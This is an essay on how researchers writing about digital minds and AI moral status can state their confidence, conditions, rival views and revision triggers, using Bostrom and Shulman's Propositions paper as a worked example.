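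Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive wording, such as "a small probability". This makes sense for climate science because it avoids suggesting a dispute where none exists. But researchers studying the post-AGI order often have no consensus, and the same wording might suggest that several experts had studied a question and agreed when only one person had thought about it. The author should state how many people have worked on the question as well as how confident she is.

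The meaning of a number is less clear when the claim is moral. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on many days, people can count how often it rains on those days. Nobody can check in this way whether an AI system ought to work without its consent. The author can tie the number to something observable, such as the chance that she will still accept the claim after a year of criticism, but this tests only whether her view is stable and not whether it is true.

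Muehlhauser (2017) did something similar with a factual claim. He wrote that his list of research reviews on insomnia was fairly complete, and made this precise in a footnote by saying he was 70 per cent confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind.

Muehlhauser gives this example in a guide to what Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, calls reasoning transparency, which is meant to help readers decide how much to change their minds. He advises authors to open with a summary, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. That support might be a careful reading of the studies, a quick skim, or a vague impression from conversations. In his own work he introduced one claim with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", and said some cost estimates came from vague memories of what people had told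 him.

This practice would have helped with one of the few numbers in the Propositions paper. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be reasonable to spend something like 0.1 per cent of an AI system's budget on storing it, so that people could revive it later. They don't explain where the figure comes from. If it is a guess, calling it one would make it less likely to become the standard rate.

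Full transparency takes a lot of work. Muehlhauser's extreme example is a review of one malaria charity by GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, which has 125 endnotes. He thinks this much documentation would take most analysts more effort than it is worth. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing* calls it suitable for GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public, but not for Open Philanthropy itself. By that reasoning, a paper that recommends a blueprint should include more documentation than one that lists questions. Muehlhauser bases his guide on experience and does not report any test of whether readers judge better when writers follow it.

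### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Authors may worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit how unsure they are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a figure, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed in Britain. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read instead that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

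Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two could have been due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number, but only by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. The range hardly affected trust in the people who produced the number. They then tested a range with 1,531 readers of a live article on the BBC News website and found no effect on trust.

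Adding just the word "estimated" to a number did not reduce trust, but it did not make people see the number as more uncertain either. A token "may" or "tentatively" could have as little effect. People also did not think a number was more uncertain when its range was four times as wide, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. An author should therefore tell readers whether a range is wide for the kind of question she is studying.

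One of the experiments used figures on migration, a subject that divides British opinion. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they responded to stated uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. This is encouraging for research on subjects as divisive as AI rights.

However, all the experiments concerned facts and statistics, mostly from official sources. People might react differently if a philosopher attached a range to a claim about what the law should be. The sentence was also much vaguer than the range, so the results may show that people dislike vagueness, whether or not it is expressed in numbers. Still, a specific statement of uncertainty probably won't make readers trust an author much less.

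### Making conditions and caveats survive quotation

"If X, then Y" is a useful form for a tentative conclusion because people who disagree about X can still agree on the whole sentence. Someone who thinks no AI system will ever suffer can accept that, if one did, its owner should not torture it. The two sides can then argue about the evidence for suffering, which is what they really disagree about.

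When a conclusion depends on a condition, the condition has to come first, because people who shorten a sentence often cut the end. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) says that "Current AI systems may be moral patients, but only if" mainstream theories about ethics or the mind are mostly wrong, or AI systems meet their requirements in some way that isn't obvious. (A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake.) Anyone who quotes only the words before the comma is left with a claim that the authors would probably reject. The same content would be harder to misquote as "Unless most mainstream theories are wrong, or AI systems meet their requirements in some hidden way, current AI systems are not moral patients."

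Conditional claims have drawbacks too. Discussing at length what people would owe a conscious AI can make consciousness seem more likely than the author believes. The author also has two probabilities to report. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that any AI system will be capable of informed consent by 2035, and is 80 per cent confident that such a system should not work without giving that consent. By her estimates, the chance that anyone will have a duty to obtain consent from an AI by 2035 is 16 per cent. A journalist could accurately report either the 80 or the 16 and give readers very different impressions, so the author should publish both, clearly labelled.

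Summaries often drop caveats, so the most important ones belong in the sentence that people are most likely to quote. The title and abstract are the next best places, because many people read nothing else. The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has "Tentative Draft" in its title, so anyone who gives the full title repeats the warning. Bostrom and Shulman's title is also fairly good, because it presents their claims as propositions, which are put forward for discussion. Their opening paragraph also includes the warning, but the online summary of their paper, which more people may see, does not.

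A specific caveat, such as "this assumes that somebody can detect every launch", gives readers something to check. If every sentence included "we tentatively suggest", readers would learn to skip the phrase, and they couldn't use it to tell which claims were weakest.

### Rivals and changes of mind

An author can give readers an alternative by stating the strongest rival view beside the conclusion. Bostrom and Shulman do this well for their principle that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Directly below it, they explain that the philosopher Mary Ann Warren thinks relationships can raise a being's status, which is why a pet might matter more than a similar wild animal. But for the claim that minds can run on silicon, they only cite two opponents in a footnote, without explaining what they believe.

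The author should ask someone who holds the rival view to describe it, as with a rival blueprint. If there is no serious rival view, she should say so, because inventing one would make a well-supported claim look disputed.

She should also tell readers what would change her mind, so that critics know what to test and readers can notice when the conclusion no longer holds. For example, she could write "I would drop this proposal if inspectors missed more than one test launch in ten", which engineers could investigate. Writing only that "further research could change this view" is useless because it is true of almost every view.

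Sometimes an author finds that nothing would change her mind, and readers need to know that too. Muehlhauser began a long study of consciousness believing that the mind is purely physical, and finished it more convinced. He told readers this and said the cause might be good arguments or his own bias. Readers could then treat the belief as one he started with rather than a finding of the study.

### Versions, triggers and names

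*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) has a version number and a date, but no list of what changed between versions. The 2022 version opened with ideas that "may seem" plausible to the authors, and in the 2023 version the ideas "seem" plausible. Bostrom and Shulman may have become more confident, or they may just have tidied the sentence.

Old drafts cause more trouble when they describe the present. Bostrom and Shulman write that asking for regulation is premature "at present", which could mean 2020, 2022 or 2023. They also write that existing AI is capable of at most narrow or rudimentary long-term planning, and their examples include GPT-3, a language model from 2020. That claim is badly out of date in October 2026. Writing "as of 2020" would have fixed both sentences.

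The paper mentions an event that would have been a good trigger for revision. Bostrom and Shulman predict no noteworthy regulation soon unless AI advances dramatically, to the point of almost human-like personal assistants. Many people would say that such assistants now exist, and American legislators have introduced bills on AI personhood. But Bostrom and Shulman never promised to revisit their advice when this happened, and in August 2026 the website still had the 2023 version.

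A revision trigger needs an event that outsiders can recognise and a person who will act on it. "When AI becomes conscious" does not work, because people would still be arguing about whether it had happened. "When a national court first decides whether an AI system can own property" is much clearer. The author should also set a review date, in case the world changes in a way that none of the triggers covers. Reviewing and revising a paper takes time, and an author who doubts that she will do it could print an expiry date instead.

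Readers may remember an idea's name after they have forgotten the rest of the paper. Bostrom and Shulman use the name "Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination" for their claim that what a being is made of doesn't affect its moral status, so anyone who rejects it seems to favour discrimination. "The claim that material doesn't affect moral status" is clumsier, but an opponent could use it without conceding anything. The usual objection to neutral names is that people forget them and invent catchier ones. A short neutral name, such as "the material question", can reduce this risk. Authors should also avoid naming an idea after its most optimistic result, since a "fair shares treaty" sounds fair whatever the shares are.

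### Whether hedging lets authors off

A critic could reply that this caution makes research useless, or protects authors from ever being wrong. The second complaint has some basis. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a forum post about another paper by Bostrom and Shulman, considers whether that paper conflicts with an older one by Bostrom. It finds no "crisp inconsistency", because Bostrom had said only that his claim may be true and the later paper was tentative as well. Bostrom and Shulman may have been honest about their doubts, but two claims that each "may" be true can hardly ever contradict each other, and readers learn little from them.

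Giving a probability solves this problem for predictions. Forecasters often score themselves with the formula (p − o)², where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Someone who says 80 per cent and is right four times in five averages 0.16, so the cautious forecaster does worse. A forecaster who only writes "may" can't be scored. Moral claims don't come true on a particular day, so for those the author has to state what would change her mind.

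Hedged work can still be useful, because researchers can be unsure whether a claim is true and still be confident about what to do. Bostrom and Shulman don't know whether today's AI systems matter morally, but they recommend storing the most advanced ones. They can recommend this firmly without settling the question of moral status. If a company spends $1 billion running a system, spending 0.1 per cent of that on storage would cost $1 million, while deleting the system might be a wrong that nobody can undo.

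Similarly, an author can tell a minister who has to choose by Friday, "I recommend the consent rule. I am 60 per cent confident that it is better than the registry, and it will be easier to replace if I am wrong." The minister can act on this much more easily than on a page of qualifications without a recommendation, and critics are right to object to papers like that.

### Rewriting the proposition on consent

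One proposition from the paper shows how these choices fit together. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI system can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. The proposition already puts its condition first, but anyone who quotes it alone will probably conclude that consent is enough to make the work acceptable. Bostrom and Shulman reject this in the next bullet, warning that developers could engineer consent and that one unusually compliant system could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

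A version that is harder to misuse might read:

> If an AI system can understand a task, can refuse it without penalty, and gives answers that show what it really wants, people should probably not make it do the task without its agreement (70 per cent confidence, version 1, October 2026). Agreement may not be enough to make the work acceptable. The main rival view is that agreement is the wrong test because developers choose what the system wants, and that their duty is to design it well. We will review this claim by October 2028, or sooner if researchers find a way to tell a real preference from a trained answer or a legislature schedules a vote on AI work.

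The 70 per cent is an invented estimate of the chance that Bostrom and Shulman would still accept the first sentence after a year of criticism. They might give a very different figure.

The conditions replace "capable of informed consent", which people could interpret in many ways. The hardest condition to meet is that answers show what the system really wants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that developers have an economic reason to shape what AI systems claim to want and believe. According to *Futures with Digital Minds*, companies may train digital minds not to claim rights, and a new model could inherit from earlier ones the belief that it has no moral standing. A "yes" from such a system would be very little evidence of what it wants. But a "yes" isn't always a sign of manipulation, because some digital minds may truly not care about things that matter a great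 deal to people, such as being switched off.

Someone who shares the rival view of the critic on LessWrong might prefer another of Bostrom and Shulman's propositions, that people should design AI systems that are likely to approve of having been created. But developers could engineer that approval as well. Bostrom and Shulman add that a mind's approval would not justify creating it if its life would probably be miserable.

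Someone who copies only the first sentence of the rewrite will keep the conditions, the confidence and the version, but lose the rival view and the review date. Even the second half of that sentence, copied alone, includes "probably". The rewrite doesn't cover a compliant system that copies itself, which needs a separate proposition.

The first sentence is about twice as long as the original, and the whole passage is several times as long. If Bostrom and Shulman expanded every bullet like this, few people would finish the paper. Following Muehlhauser's advice to concentrate on major claims, they could rewrite only the five or ten propositions that people are most likely to quote or act on, and leave the rest in a list marked as unfinished.

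### A check for reviewers

A reviewer can test a draft before publication in less than an hour:

1. Copy the boldest sentence onto a blank page and show it to someone who hasn't read the paper. Can they tell how sure the author is, and what the claim depends on?
2. Read only the title, the abstract and any summary written for a website. Is the most important caveat there?
3. Pick the three claims that matter most. Does each have its own confidence and its own kind of support?
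4. Would someone who holds the rival view accept the description of it?
5. Could an outsider tell whether a revision trigger had occurred, and who has promised to act on it?
6. Ask an AI model for a summary of 100 words. Which caveats are missing from it?

A caveat that disappears from the summary may need to move closer to the claim, though the author can't make every model keep it.

A year later, the reviewer or the author should look up how people are using the work. In a small field it may be possible to read every citation. For each one, they can note which claim it repeats, whether it presents the claim as a proposal or a finding, and which caveats it includes. They should also check whether any trigger has occurred. Here is what the check finds for four descriptions of the Propositions paper:

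| Description | How it presents the paper | Mentions that the ideas are tentative? |
|---|---|---|
| *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* | A tentative outline of claims | Yes |
| *Overreading the Future* | An essay that suggests rights for AI and calls for action | No, but calls the topic hypothetical |
| AI-written abstract of Bostrom and Shulman | A paper that proposes protections | No |
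| Bostrom's website | Specific claims that begin to stake out a position | No |

Four descriptions are too few to show how most readers understood the paper. The critic who read it most closely stated the caveat in the first sentence of the response. Bostrom can correct his own summary by adding the word "tentative", and he could ask the bibliography's editor to replace the AI-written abstract with the paper's opening paragraph. If later citations still leave out the caveat, the next version of the paper should put it in the propositions that people quote.
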